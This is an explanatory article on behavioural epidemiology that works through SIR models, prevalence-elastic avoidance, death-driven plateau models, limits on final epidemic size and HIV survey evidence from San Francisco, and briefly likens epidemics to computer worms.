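# Behavioural epidemiology: how avoidance slows epidemics, and whether it would slow self-copying software

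## How epidemics grow, and what prevalence-elastic avoidance means

Behavioural epidemiology studies how people's reactions to an infectious disease change its course. Such reactions are old. Boccaccio described healthy people shunning the sick during the plague, and in the influenza pandemic of 1918 people in the United States and the United Kingdom cut their social contacts as cases rose, as *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* notes. If contact spreads an infection and fear of infection reduces contact, this feedback loop should slow the epidemic, though the size of the effect is much less obvious. A similar question arises for computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network, because the owners of those machines can also react, by disconnecting or repairing them.

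### An epidemic in which nobody reacts

Most epidemic models descend from the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It sorts a population into people who can catch the disease, people who have it and can pass it on, and people who have recovered and are immune. Write S, I and R for the three shares of the population, which add up to 1. I is then the prevalence, the share infected at a given time. The shares change as follows:

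dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone they met were susceptible. The recovery rate γ is one divided by the average length of the illness. The term βSI is the incidence, the rate of new infections. It is a product because a susceptible person must meet an infected person for each new case to occur, and in this model people meet at random.

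Take an illness that lasts ten days (γ = 0.1 per day) with β = 0.3 per day. The first case infects 0.3 people a day for ten days, or three in all. This total is the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and behaves normally. McAdams (2020) explains in *Economic epidemiology in the wake of Covid-19* that R0 equals β/γ in the SIR model, and that an infection with R0 below 1 dies out. In this example R0 is 3, so one case leads to 3 new cases, then 9, then 27. Prevalence at first doubles about every three and a half days.

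As immune people accumulate, a smaller share of an infected person's contacts lead to new infections. The effective reproduction number, Rt, is the average number of people one case infects at time t, given current immunity and behaviour. If behaviour never changes, Rt = R0 × S, where S is the fraction of people still susceptible. The epidemic grows while Rt is above 1 and shrinks once it is below. With R0 = 3, Rt reaches 1 when a third of people remain susceptible, so the herd immunity threshold is two thirds, or 1 − 1/R0 in general. Immunity can come from vaccination instead of infection. *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* calculates the required vaccine coverage by dividing the threshold by the vaccine's efficacy. For R0 = 3 and a vaccine that works in 95 percent of people, this gives about 70 percent. The threshold formula holds only if people mix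 evenly, which real populations approximate at best.

Crossing the threshold does not stop the epidemic. In the example, about 30 percent of the population is infected at that moment, and these people go on infecting others at a declining rate. By the end, about 94 percent have had the disease. McAdams points out that in this model some people always escape infection.

### Contact as another way down

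In the equations above β is a constant, so people mix as freely at the height of the epidemic as on its first day. Epstein, Parker and colleagues (2008), in *Coupled Contagion Dynamics of Fear and Disease*, thought that reasonable for the common cold and known to be false for AIDS. The repair is simple to write down. Let c stand for contact as a fraction of its normal level. Then

Rt = R0 × S × c

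With R0 = 3 and nobody immune, a cut in contact of more than two thirds brings Rt below 1. If 40 percent of people are already immune, a cut of about 44 percent is enough.

Contact can fall because a government closes schools and restaurants, or because people choose to stay away, which is called voluntary avoidance. A given fall in c has the same effect on Rt either way, and governments and citizens tend to become alarmed in the same weeks, so the two causes are hard to tell apart in data.

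A frightened population changes Rt but not R0. Epidemiologists define R0 at some baseline of contact, so it already reflects local customs, crowding and hygiene. Breban and Vardavas (2026), in *Modeling the impact of human behavior on infectious disease epidemiology*, complain that some people, including journalists covering COVID-19, have treated R0 as purely biological.

Lowering Rt by reducing contact is less durable than lowering it through lasting immunity, because contact can return to normal within days. *An integrated framework for building trustworthy data-driven epidemiological models*, which models COVID-19 in New York City, separates the two effects with a "control reproduction number", Rc, the equivalent of R0 while control measures are in force, and a matching immunity threshold of 1 − 1/Rc. If people in the running example halve their contact, Rc is 1.5, and infections start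 to decline once a third of the population is immune. The herd immunity threshold under normal contact is still two thirds. If everyone goes back to normal at that point, two thirds of the population is still susceptible, and Rt jumps to 3 × 2/3 = 2.

### The economists and AIDS

Economists took up the subject in the 1990s because of HIV. People with HIV do not recover and become immune, so the epidemic lacks the growing immunity that eventually stops an SIR epidemic. In the simplest model with no recovery and a fixed population, everyone ends up infected. HIV also spreads mainly through acts that people choose.

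Posner and Philipson (1993), in *Private Choices and Public Health*, a judge and an economist, treated unprotected sex as a transaction that goes ahead only if both partners expect to gain from it. Eskridge and Weimer (1994), in *The Economics Epidemic in an AIDS Perspective*, a review of that book, give the rule for the first partner, leaving out the small chance of transmission in any one act:

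expected gain = B − C × (1 − P1) × P2

B is the benefit, C is the cost of becoming infected, and P1 and P2 are the person's estimates of the probability that the first and second partners, respectively, already have the virus. As the infection spreads, P2 rises, and for some people the result turns negative. According to the book, medical models that ignored this predicted too much AIDS. The term (1 − P1) has the opposite effect, because someone who believes he is probably already infected has little left to lose.

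Eskridge and Weimer admired rational choice theory but were unpersuaded. They wrote that the medical literature had largely anticipated the idea that people adjust to risk. Their more serious objection was that most HIV infections did not result from informed and voluntary decisions. Before 1982 people did not know the virus existed; later, partners lied, teenagers had the facts wrong, and addiction or coercion left others with little choice. This limits the feedback without refuting it, because people can respond only to a risk signal, meaning the information about danger that reaches them, such as reported deaths, news, or the illness of someone they know. The signal may lag far behind the prevalence or run ahead of it.

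*Rational Epidemics and Their Public Control* (Geoffard and Philipson, 1996) then built the individual's choice into a model of the whole epidemic. A later survey, *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* (Philipson, 1999), put the prevalence elasticity at the centre of the field. This is the percentage change in protective behaviour for a one percent change in prevalence. Prevalence-elastic avoidance is self-protection that rises and falls with prevalence or perceived risk.

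### The reservation prevalence

In the model of Geoffard and Philipson a healthy person decides in each period whether to take protection. Protection costs something now, in pleasure, company or income, and keeps the person healthy until the next period. Going without it brings infection with probability βI, which rises in step with prevalence. A person who weighs the one against the other goes unprotected as long as

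cost of protection this period > βI × H

where H is the loss that infection would bring, discounted because much of it lies in the future. Only I changes as the epidemic grows, so there is one prevalence at which the two sides are equal:

K = cost of protection / (β × H)

A person lives normally while prevalence is below a threshold K, called the reservation prevalence, and takes protection when it is above K. K is higher when protection is more burdensome or the person is more impatient, and lower when infection is more harmful or spreads more easily.

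Suppose a month of normal contact would carry a 10 percent chance of infection if everybody else were infected, and infection is as bad as a thousand months of protection. Then K is 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1 percent. If protection is twice as burdensome, K is 2 percent. If the disease is a tenth as bad, K is 10 percent, and the infection can spread widely before this person starts taking protection.

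A population responds gradually, even though each person switches all at once, because people's thresholds differ. An old person with a pension will usually have a lower K than a young one who is paid by the shift. At any prevalence, the people still exposed are those whose K lies above it. The elasticity therefore depends on how many people have thresholds close to the current prevalence, and it need not stay constant. Once the cautious have withdrawn, a further rise in prevalence may cause very few others to withdraw.

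The rule also assumes that people are purely selfish, so it gives an infected person no reason to stay at home. It cannot account for the villagers of Eyam in Yorkshire, who quarantined themselves to keep the plague from spreading beyond the village.

### When the risk to each person falls

The chance per day that a susceptible person catches the infection is β × c × I. Now suppose contact falls with elasticity e, so that each one percent rise in prevalence lowers contact by e percent. Contact is then proportional to I^(−e), and the risk is proportional to

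I × I^(−e) = I^(1 − e)

So a one percent rise in prevalence changes the risk to each susceptible person by (1 − e) percent. The risk falls only if e exceeds 1. For a doubling of prevalence the figures are these:

| Elasticity e | Contact | Risk to each susceptible person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | doubles |
| 0.5 | falls 29 percent | rises 41 percent |
| 1 | falls 50 percent | unchanged |
| 2 | falls 75 percent | falls 50 percent |

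Philipson emphasised the last case because in a model with fixed behaviour, the risk to the uninfected always rises with prevalence. A falling risk in real data would therefore support the economists' view. He conceded that this evidence would not be conclusive, because if people differ in ways the data do not record, those at most risk tend to be infected first, and the risk among the rest falls even if nobody changes their behaviour.

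His own version of the condition looks stricter than the one above because he measures elasticity differently. On his formula, with the other terms held fixed, the elasticity must exceed 1/(1 − I), which rises from 1.01 when 1 percent are infected to 2 when half are. He applies the elasticity to the share of the whole population that is healthy and exposed, which shrinks as infections rise partly because fewer people remain uninfected. Measured as contact per uninfected person, the condition is e > 1 at any prevalence.

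It would be a mistake to read this as the condition for avoidance to work. Suppose that, with R0 = 3, people live normally until prevalence reaches 0.1 percent and then cut contact with an elasticity of only one half. Contact is down to a third of normal, and Rt down to about 1, at a prevalence of 0.9 percent. Without any reaction growth would have gone on to 30 percent. Yet on the way from 0.1 to 0.9 percent the risk to each susceptible person tripled. (The sum flatters avoidance somewhat, since these people react at once and to the true prevalence. A response lag, the time between an infection and the change of behaviour it causes, would let prevalence climb further.)

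### The wider modelling field

Researchers outside economics also modelled this. In 1978, Capasso and Serio changed the SIR equations because people may reduce their contacts when very many are infected. By 2010 there were dozens of models, and Funk, Salathé and Jansen sorted those in which people react voluntarily to information from outside in their review that year, *Modelling the influence of human behaviour on the spread of infectious diseases*.

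Information about an epidemic may be global, such as news and official counts that reach everybody, or local, such as illness among friends and neighbours. Local information produces caution where the infection is, and in some models awareness that spreads around an outbreak stops it altogether. Funk and colleagues also distinguish information that tracks prevalence from beliefs that can spread independently of it, such as the false belief that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. Epstein and colleagues use this point to argue against the economists. They cite a mass flight from Surat, in India, over pneumonic plague. By their account, nobody confirmed a single case, so an elasticity with respect to prevalence could not explain the flight.

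The other distinction concerns what the behaviour changes:

- It can move a person from one group to another, as vaccination moves someone from susceptible to immune. That step is often irreversible.
- It can lower a rate in the equations, usually β, as masks and fewer meetings do. This lasts as long as the person keeps it up.
- It can change who meets whom. Philipson notes that if uninfected people chose only uninfected partners, HIV would stop spreading with no fall in the total amount of sex.

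Changes in who meets whom can also do harm. Epstein and colleagues simulated a disease and the fear of it spreading among 1,800 people on a grid. When nobody acted on the fear, 99.9 percent caught the disease on average. When everyone who became afraid hid, 27.8 percent caught it. When a tenth of the population fled instead of hiding, 64 percent did.

These results are about models, and Funk and colleagues found that modellers had almost never checked their assumptions against measured behaviour. COVID-19 brought a second wave of economists and far more data to the field, but Breban and Vardavas still consider such models to have limited influence on public health practice.

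### Slowing, ending and sparing

Avoidance slows an epidemic if it makes Rt lower than it would otherwise have been. Any cut in contact does this, however small the elasticity, unless the contact moves elsewhere. Avoidance ends an epidemic only if Rt stays below 1 until no infected people are left. It leaves many people uninfected if the final size, the share infected by the end, is well below what it would have been without avoidance (94 percent in the running example).

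The economists' own theory gives a reason not to infer the second claim from the first. If people protect themselves because prevalence is high, they stop when it is low. Philipson applied this to vaccines. Below some prevalence, people no longer think a vaccine worth its price, susceptible people accumulate, and the disease returns. He noted that of roughly forty vaccines on the market, only the smallpox vaccine had eradicated its disease. That fits his argument, though other obstacles, such as infections that persist in animals, would produce much the same record. A small outbreak may still die out by chance before anyone relaxes. A large one that has left most people susceptible can easily start again, and the model by Epstein and colleagues produces a second wave when frightened people come out of hiding too early.

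Whether avoidance prevents infections or only delays them depends on how long it lasts and what happens in the meantime. In the grid simulation, the frightened hid for 800 periods, longer than the epidemic lasted on average in any of the three cases, so few of them can have come back while the disease was still circulating. That explains much of the 27.8 percent. People who hide for a month and come back to a circulating virus may only have postponed their infection, unless a vaccine arrives first. So a survey in which people report fewer partners, or phone records that show emptier streets, can support only the claim that avoidance slowed the epidemic. Showing that it prevented infections requires a count of how many people had been infected by the end, and a believable estimate of how many would have been if nobody had reacted.

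## What models of the feedback predict

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation published forecasts that influenced US state and national policy. The first versions assumed that deaths would fall after their peak about as fast as they had risen. But in many states deaths stayed near their peak for weeks or declined slowly, although most people had not yet caught the virus. In *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) asked whether people's reactions to the deaths could produce such a plateau or slow decline.

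### A plateau instead of a peak

Their model is the SIR model with a short extra stage, in which people have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on. The important change is to the incidence, which is βSI when nobody reacts. Weitz and colleagues divide it by a number that grows with the death rate:

new infections per day = βSI / (1 + (δ/δc)^k)

Here δ is the number of deaths per day, which serves as the risk signal. The critical level δc is the death rate at which people have halved their contact. The exponent k sets how sharply they react around that level. So contact, as a fraction of normal, is

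c = 1 / (1 + (δ/δc)^k)

With k = 1, people respond gradually. They give up a third of their contact when deaths are at half the critical level and two thirds when deaths are at twice that level. With k = 4, they give up only 6 percent at half the critical level and 94 percent at twice that level.

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so Rt is roughly R0 × c. Infections stop growing when this equals 1:

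R0 / (1 + (δ/δc)^k) = 1

(δ/δc)^k = R0 − 1

δ = δc × (R0 − 1)^(1/k)

If deaths rise above this level, people cut their contact further and Rt falls below 1. If deaths drop below it, people relax and Rt rises above 1. Deaths therefore tend to return to this level, and the curve has a plateau instead of the SIR model's peak.

Weitz and colleagues simulated a population of 10 million with R0 = 3, a critical level of 50 deaths a day and an infection that kills 1 percent of those who catch it. The formula gives these plateaus:

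| k | Deaths per day | Infections per day | Days to infect two thirds of the population at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 667 |
| 2 | 71 | 7,100 | 943 |
| 4 | 59 | 5,900 | 1,121 |

The last column is a lower bound on the time to herd immunity, because infections slow as people become immune. Holding Rt at 1 then takes less avoidance, so fewer daily deaths are enough to frighten people into it. The plateau slopes down along δ = δc × (R0 × S − 1)^(1/k). For k = 1, daily deaths halve about every 460 days. After 667 days there would still be about 37 deaths a day, and 58 percent of the population would be susceptible.

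In every row of the table, people have cut their contact to a third of normal, which is the level that holds an epidemic with an R0 of 3 steady while nearly everyone is susceptible. People's attitudes determine how many deaths it takes to keep contact that low. If a population tolerates twice as many deaths before reacting, its deaths level off twice as high, but its members can't have any more contact in the short run.

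Because people in the model respond to deaths, the length of the plateau also depends on how deadly the disease is. If it killed one in a thousand infected people instead of one in a hundred, the plateau for k = 1 would still be at 100 deaths a day, but there would be 100,000 infections a day, and the supply of susceptible people would shrink within months. Long plateaus therefore occur with diseases that frighten people a lot relative to how many they infect. Weitz and colleagues found the same when they varied the critical level from 5 to 500 deaths a day. Deaths stayed nearly constant for a very long time at the low end, while immunity brought them down fairly quickly at the high end.

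The exponent k also corresponds to an elasticity. At the plateau, a one percent rise in deaths lowers contact by k × (R0 − 1)/R0 percent, which is 0.67 for k = 1 and 2.67 for k = 4. An elasticity below 1 is therefore enough to stop the growth here too, with about 0.6 percent of the population infectious at any time.

These predictions depend on an equation that Weitz and colleagues chose because it is simple and plausible, rather than deriving it from measured behaviour. Other functions that fall as the death rate rises would also produce a plateau, but at a different height.

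### Late reactions and strong ones

People in the model react to deaths, which come after infections. With these parameters, infections at first double a little faster than every four days. If every death came two weeks later than in the basic model, infections would grow about fifteenfold in the extra time before people saw the deaths and reacted. People would then cut contact by far more than a plateau requires, and keep it low while those infected weeks earlier went on dying. By the time deaths subsided, few infections would be left. People would go out again, and a new wave would start.

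Weitz and colleagues tested this by adding a hospital stay before death and varying its average length from 7 to 28 days. Infections overshot the plateau and then oscillated around it, with larger swings when the stay was longer.

A lag in people's response to prevalence has a worse effect when the response is sharp. Aadland, Finnoff and Huang (2011), in *The Dynamics of Economic Epidemiology Equilibria*, studied people who choose their number of contacts once per period, weighing the pleasure of each contact against the risk. In a simplified version of their argument, contact falls by e percent when prevalence, I, rises by one percent. Suppose the infection leaves no immunity and everyone recovers within one period. The risk to each susceptible person, and so roughly the next period's prevalence, is then proportional to I^(1 − e), and a one percent rise in prevalence becomes a change of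 (1 − e) percent in the next period. With e = 0.5, half of the rise remains. With e = 1.5, the rise becomes a fall of half a percent, then a rise of a quarter of a percent, and the disturbance dies away. With e = 3, it becomes a fall of 2 percent, then a rise of 4 percent, and the swings keep growing. The swings grow when e is above 2, which is also about the threshold Aadland and colleagues found in their full model.

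There is no reason to look for the number 2 in real data, because the model uses year-long periods, its parameters were not fitted to any disease, and the instability did not appear at all in the version with permanent immunity. But the arithmetic does mean that a stronger reaction does not always slow an epidemic more steadily. People who react strongly to old information can be most careful after the danger has passed and least careful as it returns.

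Mohammed and Alsammani (2026), in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness*, found that waves of this kind can occur even without slow news. Most models, including that of Weitz and colleagues, multiply transmission by a factor that depends on the current signal, so everyone returns to circulation as soon as the signal fades. Mohammed and Alsammani instead move people between two groups, those who mix and those who have withdrawn. The level of alarm determines how quickly people switch groups, and it rises with prevalence and wears off through fatigue.

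If people move between the groups instantly, the model reduces to the usual kind, and Mohammed and Alsammani prove that its steady state is stable, so prevalence settles at a constant level after a small disturbance. If people take days or weeks to return to circulation, prevalence can rise and fall indefinitely. The time people stay at home acts as a lag of its own, because the number of people in circulation today depends on how alarmed people were some time ago.

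The finding about endless cycles comes from numerical calculations for particular parameters, and it depends on a constant supply of new susceptible people, which the model gets from a birth and death rate of 2 percent per day. Mohammed and Alsammani acknowledge that no human population is like this and that they chose the rate partly for convenience. At this rate, even a population that never reacts has waves, though they die away. So the result shows that the duration of protective behaviour can cause waves, but not how far apart they would be in a real city.

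### Memory and fatigue

So far people have responded only to the current danger. Weitz and colleagues also let them remember. In this version the denominator has a further term, where D is the total number of deaths so far and Dc is a critical total:

1 + (δ/δc)^k + (D/Dc)^k

Daily deaths can fall, but total deaths cannot. Once D is large enough, people remain careful even on a day when nobody dies. Setting δ to zero and Rt to 1, again with nearly everyone susceptible, gives the total at which memory alone stops growth:

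D = Dc × (R0 − 1)^(1/k)

With R0 = 3, k = 2 and a critical total of 5,000 deaths, infections peak when total deaths reach about 7,100. If 1 percent of infections are fatal, about 710,000 people out of 10 million have been infected by then. Deaths fall quickly after the peak, and the epidemic ends with most of the population never infected. Weitz and colleagues found such declines for critical totals of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 deaths, but in a model where people never forget past deaths.

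Weitz and colleagues also added fatigue, which has the opposite effect, because movement in most of the states they examined had begun to recover before deaths peaked, and neither of their earlier versions allowed that. In the new version, deaths first reduce movement, but as total deaths accumulate people tire of staying at home, and movement returns to its old level whatever the danger. If nothing else has changed, infections climb to about the levels expected with no reaction, and immunity stops them. If people go out as much as before but have made each meeting safer, with masks for example, there is one peak and then a decline.

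Both versions assume that people tire equally of staying at home, but in only one has a less tiring precaution replaced it. A model that represents behaviour by a single number cannot distinguish the two versions, and neither can an observer who has only movement records.

Mohammed and Alsammani give a compact expression for what fatigue costs in the long run. Let A be the level of alarm, between 0 and 1. It grows at the rate ρ × I × (1 − A) and wears off at the rate ω × A. When the two balance,

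I = (ω/ρ) × A / (1 − A)

If an alarm level of one half is needed to hold the infection steady, then with the model's standard values, ω = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5 per day, prevalence must be 2 percent to keep people that alarmed. If their alarm faded half as fast, about 1 percent would be enough. As fatigue approaches zero, so does the required prevalence. As in the plateau argument, but now in a population with births, the infection persists at the level that renews people's fear as quickly as it fades.

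### Why Rt settles near 1

The models above treat the public as a single group that reacts in the same way. *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* (Manrubia and Zanette, 2021) simulates 10 million individuals who do not coordinate. Each has a willingness to take risks, with an upper limit that differs from person to person. At every step, this willingness falls in proportion to the share of the population infected. It rises each time the person is exposed without becoming infected.

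The epidemic has one wave if people regain confidence slowly and more if they regain it faster. One setting produces three waves and a setting four times as fast produces nine, with each wave smaller than the last. Rt swings above and below 1, and its average over the whole epidemic comes closer to 1 as the number of waves increases.

A simplified version with three equations explains the cycle. There is a critical prevalence at which people's fear and their returning confidence balance, about 1 percent in the example that Manrubia and Zanette work through. The epidemic then goes round as follows:

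1. Prevalence passes the critical level, and people start to take fewer risks.
2. Their caution brings Rt below 1, and prevalence peaks and begins to fall.
3. Prevalence drops below the critical level, and people start to take more risks.
4. Their confidence brings Rt above 1 again, and the next wave begins.

Each wave leaves fewer people susceptible. When too few are left for Rt to rise above 1 again even under normal behaviour, the waves stop and the infection dies out. In the worked example, where R0 is 3, this happens after the third wave.

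Manrubia and Zanette point out that estimates of Rt for many countries hovered around 1 after the first waves of COVID-19, whatever measures the governments had taken. This is weaker evidence for their mechanism than it looks, because if an infection neither disappears nor explodes over a long period, its prevalence ends up near where it began, and its Rt must average about 1. Governments that tighten rules when hospitals fill and loosen them afterwards would produce the same pattern, and Manrubia and Zanette acknowledge that official measures also rise and fall in this way. They present the model as a proof of concept.

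### The least that an epidemic can infect

In all of the models, avoidance slows the epidemic, as the first of the three claims holds. It also lowers the peak, often by a large factor. Whether it leaves many people uninfected depends on what happens at the end of the epidemic, and the number who escape infection has a limit that does not depend on how frightened people were in the middle.

Suppose avoidance fades as prevalence does, and nothing else changes. When almost no infections are left, contact is back to normal, so c = 1 and

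Rt = R0 × S

If this is above 1, the few remaining infections multiply and the epidemic starts again. It can be over for good only when

S ≤ 1/R0

*Epidemics with Behavior* (2021) analyses a model in which people choose how much distance to keep. It proves that the share of the population still susceptible at the end cannot exceed 1/R0, however easy distancing is, because people stop distancing as the epidemic vanishes. With R0 = 3, at least 67 percent of the population is infected, compared with about 94 percent if nobody reacts.

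The 27 percentage points between 67 and 94 percent are the overshoot, the infections that occur after the population has reached the herd immunity threshold. Avoidance can prevent these infections if it keeps prevalence low while the population approaches the threshold. *The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (2024) derives a special case in which the final size exactly equals the threshold. The sloping plateau described earlier also has no overshoot, since its deaths approach zero as S approaches 1/R0. In a population of 10 million with a fatality rate of 1 percent, eliminating the overshoot would prevent about 27,000 of 94,000 deaths.

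Early caution alone does not guarantee this reduction in infections. If people resume normal contact while nearly everyone is still susceptible, they have only postponed an epidemic that infects 94 percent of the population. *Unraveling the role of adapting risk perception during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) finds both outcomes in one model. For some parameter values the final susceptible share is close to 1/R0, and for others it is barely higher than if people had not reacted. The outcome depends on how many people are infected at the time immunity starts to bring infections down. If a fifth of the population is infected then, many more people will catch the disease before the epidemic ends.

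Dasaratha (2022), in *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses*, gives an idea of how near to the limit selfish caution might come. People in his model choose a level of activity. Activity is worth something to them, with diminishing returns, and it exposes them to infection, which costs an amount C. Their best choice is

activity = 1 / (2a + C × β × SI/(S + I))

where a sets how quickly the returns diminish, and the fraction reflects that people do not know whether they are already infected. When C is zero they live normally. Infections depend on the square of activity, because a meeting takes two people and both have cut back.

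Dasaratha used an R0 of 2.5, so the limit on final size is 60 percent, not 67. These are his results:

| Cost of an infection | Final size | Time in which almost all infections occur |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88 percent | three months |
| Three months of normal activity | 64 percent | two years |
| Six months of normal activity | 61 percent | two years |

A moderate fear of infection already prevents most of the infections that avoidance can prevent. Doubling the harm from infection spares only another 3 percent of the population, because at most 4 percent more could be spared. The same limit would explain why Manrubia and Zanette found that the share of people still susceptible at the end hardly depended on how quickly people became afraid or stopped being afraid. The effect on timing is much larger, with the infections taking about eight times as long to occur.

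The limit is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that everyone has the same normal level of contact. In Manrubia and Zanette's simulations, the boldest people tend to catch the infection first, and those who remain were more careful to begin with. When they return to normal, they still have less contact than the original average. Rt is then lower than R0 × S, and more than 1/R0 of the population can escape infection. How much more depends on how widely people differ and on whether the differences last. For example, a person who stays at home this month because of a new baby may go out every night next year.

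### What escapes the limit

The derivation relied on three assumptions, each of which can fail: contact returns to normal, people become immune only by catching the infection, and the number of infected people can be treated as a continuous quantity.

A vaccine removes the second condition. On the plateau with 10,000 infections a day and k = 1, about 28 percent of the population has caught the infection after a year. If a fully effective vaccine then reached everyone else at once, 72 percent would escape infection, compared with a third under the limit alone. Most of the infections that avoidance had postponed would never happen. The value of the delay depends almost entirely on whether a vaccine or a good treatment arrives during it, which the epidemic itself does not determine.

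Lasting change removes the first condition. If contact settles at a fraction c of its old level for good, the limit becomes

S ≤ 1 / (R0 × c)

With R0 = 3, permanently cutting transmission by one third raises the share of people who can escape infection from 33 to 50 percent. A permanent cut of more than two thirds would prevent the epidemic, but few populations would accept it. Smaller changes that demand little, such as washing hands or staying at home with a fever, seem more likely to last, and each slightly raises the share who can escape.

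*How complex behavioural contagion can prevent infectious diseases from becoming endemic* (2026) proposes that people may keep up a precaution after the danger has gone because they copy one another. If the rate at which people take up a precaution is proportional to how many others already follow it, there is only one stable state without disease, and the infection becomes endemic if it can invade that state. If people need reinforcement from several others before they join in, two stable states are possible, one in which few people take the precaution and one in which most do. An epidemic can push the population from the first to the second, where copying sustains the precaution and the infection dies out.

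This requires people to adopt the precaution much faster than they drop it, and the precaution must strongly reduce transmission. The paper cites habits that persisted after the SARS epidemic as evidence that such change happens. Persistence after one outbreak does not show that a habit strong enough to keep Rt below 1 would last for decades.

Chance matters when few people are infected. In the equations, a thousandth of an infected person can start the next wave, but in a real town the last case may not infect anyone. In the simplest random version of the SIR model, the probability that n cases under normal contact all fail to start an epidemic is (1/R0)^n. With R0 = 3, this is 33 percent for one case, 4 percent for three and less than one in 50,000 for ten. If continued avoidance holds Rt at 1.2, the probability for ten cases rises to 16 percent. If it holds Rt below 1 for long enough,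 extinction is certain.

So a small, isolated community that overreacts has a fair chance of eliminating an infection while most of its members are still susceptible. A country on the plateau described above has no chance of doing this, because 60,000 people are infectious at once. After the infection dies out, the community is as vulnerable to a new case as it was at the start, and it stays safe only while it keeps infected visitors out or its people stay careful.

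### Why the feedback hinders eradication

The behaviour that lowers the peak also makes a disease hard to eliminate. Aadland and colleagues note that the disease-free state is generally unstable in models like theirs. When nobody is infected, nobody has a reason to take precautions, so a single imported case arrives in a population that is behaving normally. Citing Geoffard and Philipson, they add that a government may have limited power to eradicate a disease if people drop their protection as prevalence falls.

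The plateau formula puts numbers on this. Suppose a public programme, better ventilation for instance, makes every contact a third less likely to transmit the infection. R0 falls from 3 to 2. If people did not adjust, infections on the plateau would start to shrink at once. But they do adjust, and deaths settle at a new level:

| k | Deaths per day at R0 = 3 | Deaths per day at R0 = 2 | Reduction |
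|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 percent |
| 2 | 71 | 50 | 29 percent |
| 4 | 59 | 50 | 16 percent |

Contact meanwhile rises from a third of normal to a half. People have taken much of the benefit as greater freedom, which is valuable but is not what the health ministry was measuring. The more sharply people respond to deaths, the less the programme reduces deaths. It eliminates the disease only if it brings R0 × S below 1 at normal contact. Voluntary avoidance does not help with that last step, because by then people have stopped avoiding contact.

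Dasaratha finds conditions under which making contact slightly safer causes more infections, because people more than offset the change by increasing their activity. In his model this happens exactly when people have cut their activity to less than half of normal. Infections are proportional to the transmission rate β times activity squared. When the risk has already made activity very low, a small fall in β prompts enough extra activity to outweigh it. A partly effective treatment can likewise raise the total harm from new infections by making people less afraid of them.

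Whether an epidemic reaches this region depends on R0. At the peak Rt is 1, so contact cannot be lower than 1/R0 of normal. With R0 = 2.5, the minimum is 40 percent of normal contact, which corresponds to 63 percent of normal activity. The paradox does not arise at that level. With R0 = 7, an estimate for the delta variant of the COVID-19 virus, activity can fall to 38 percent of normal, and in Dasaratha's simulation the paradox appears near and after the peak.

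The result depends on the assumed value of activity. When Dasaratha made the returns to activity diminish more steeply, the paradox appeared at both values of R0, and when he made them diminish less steeply, it appeared at neither. The paradox also concerns the rate of infection at a given moment, so it is not an argument against masks or treatments in general. He concludes that such measures work well alone when prevalence is low, but that near the peak of a severe epidemic they need to be combined with efforts to keep people apart.

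Protecting oneself against a mosquito-borne disease can put others at risk, because a mosquito that cannot bite someone behind a net may bite a neighbour instead. *A model for mosquito-borne epidemic outbreaks with information-dependent protective behaviour* (De Reggi, Pugliese and colleagues, 2026) shows that protection by part of the population can either lower or raise R0. R0 can rise because the bites concentrate on fewer people, and someone who is bitten often is more likely both to catch the infection and to pass it to another mosquito. People in the model also react to past as well as present prevalence. Depending on the parameters, their reaction either helps to contain the outbreak with few people infected or prolongs it through a series of shrinking waves.

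## HIV: surveys and panel studies

HIV is well suited to measuring how strongly people react to an epidemic, because it spreads mainly through acts that interviewers can ask about, and slowly enough for a study to follow the same people for years. But causation runs both ways. Risky sex spreads HIV, so people in places with a lot of HIV tend to have taken more risks, which can hide any caution the epidemic has caused.

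### A falling risk in San Francisco

The San Francisco Men's Health Study sampled households in selected parts of the city and followed unmarried men aged 25 to 54 through 15 half-yearly waves between 1983 and 1992. Philipson plots data from only the men who stayed to the end. The share who were infected rose over the study. The share of uninfected men who caught the virus in each half-year started at no more than 4 percent and fell, with practically no new infections from about the tenth wave. Philipson takes this fall as suggestive evidence of prevalence-elastic avoidance, meaning avoidance that increases as infection becomes more common.

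The fall in risk is hard to explain by a response to prevalence, which stayed between 38 and 44 percent throughout, a rise of at most a sixth. For that rise to halve the risk to each uninfected man, the elasticity of risky behaviour with respect to prevalence would have to be nearly 6, and the risk fell by much more than half. Auld (2006), in *Estimating Behavioral Response to the AIDS Epidemic*, used a longitudinal survey of gay men in San Francisco in the 1980s and found an elasticity of about 0.5: the average man cut risky behaviour by 5 percent when local prevalence rose by 10 percent. With that elasticity, the risk should have risen by a few percent.

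Perhaps the men were reacting to seeing friends fall ill and die, rather than to prevalence. HIV takes years to cause symptoms, so they could not see how many people carried it. Deaths from AIDS multiplied over the same period.

Philipson concedes the other explanation, that the men at most risk were infected first. This alone could have produced the whole curve. Suppose 8 percent of the uninfected men run a 30 percent risk every half-year, the rest run a risk of 0.2 percent, and none of them ever changes his habits. The average risk is 2.6 percent at first. Nine half-years later, nearly all of the high-risk men have caught the virus, and the average risk among those still uninfected is 0.3 percent. About 9 percent of the initially uninfected men have become infected, enough to raise prevalence from 38 to 44 percent. The numbers are invented, but the resulting changes match the observed ones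 in size, so the curve alone is weak evidence that anybody changed his habits.

In November 1983, McKusick, Horstman and Coates asked 655 men about their sexual practices in the previous month and in the same month a year earlier (*AIDS and sexual behavior reported by gay men in San Francisco*, 1985). They deliberately included men who went to bathhouses and gay bars, men who went to neither, and men in steady relationships. The bathhouse users reported little change in how often they went or how many partners they had. Similarly, high-risk men in Auld's data cut back less than low-risk men as prevalence rose.

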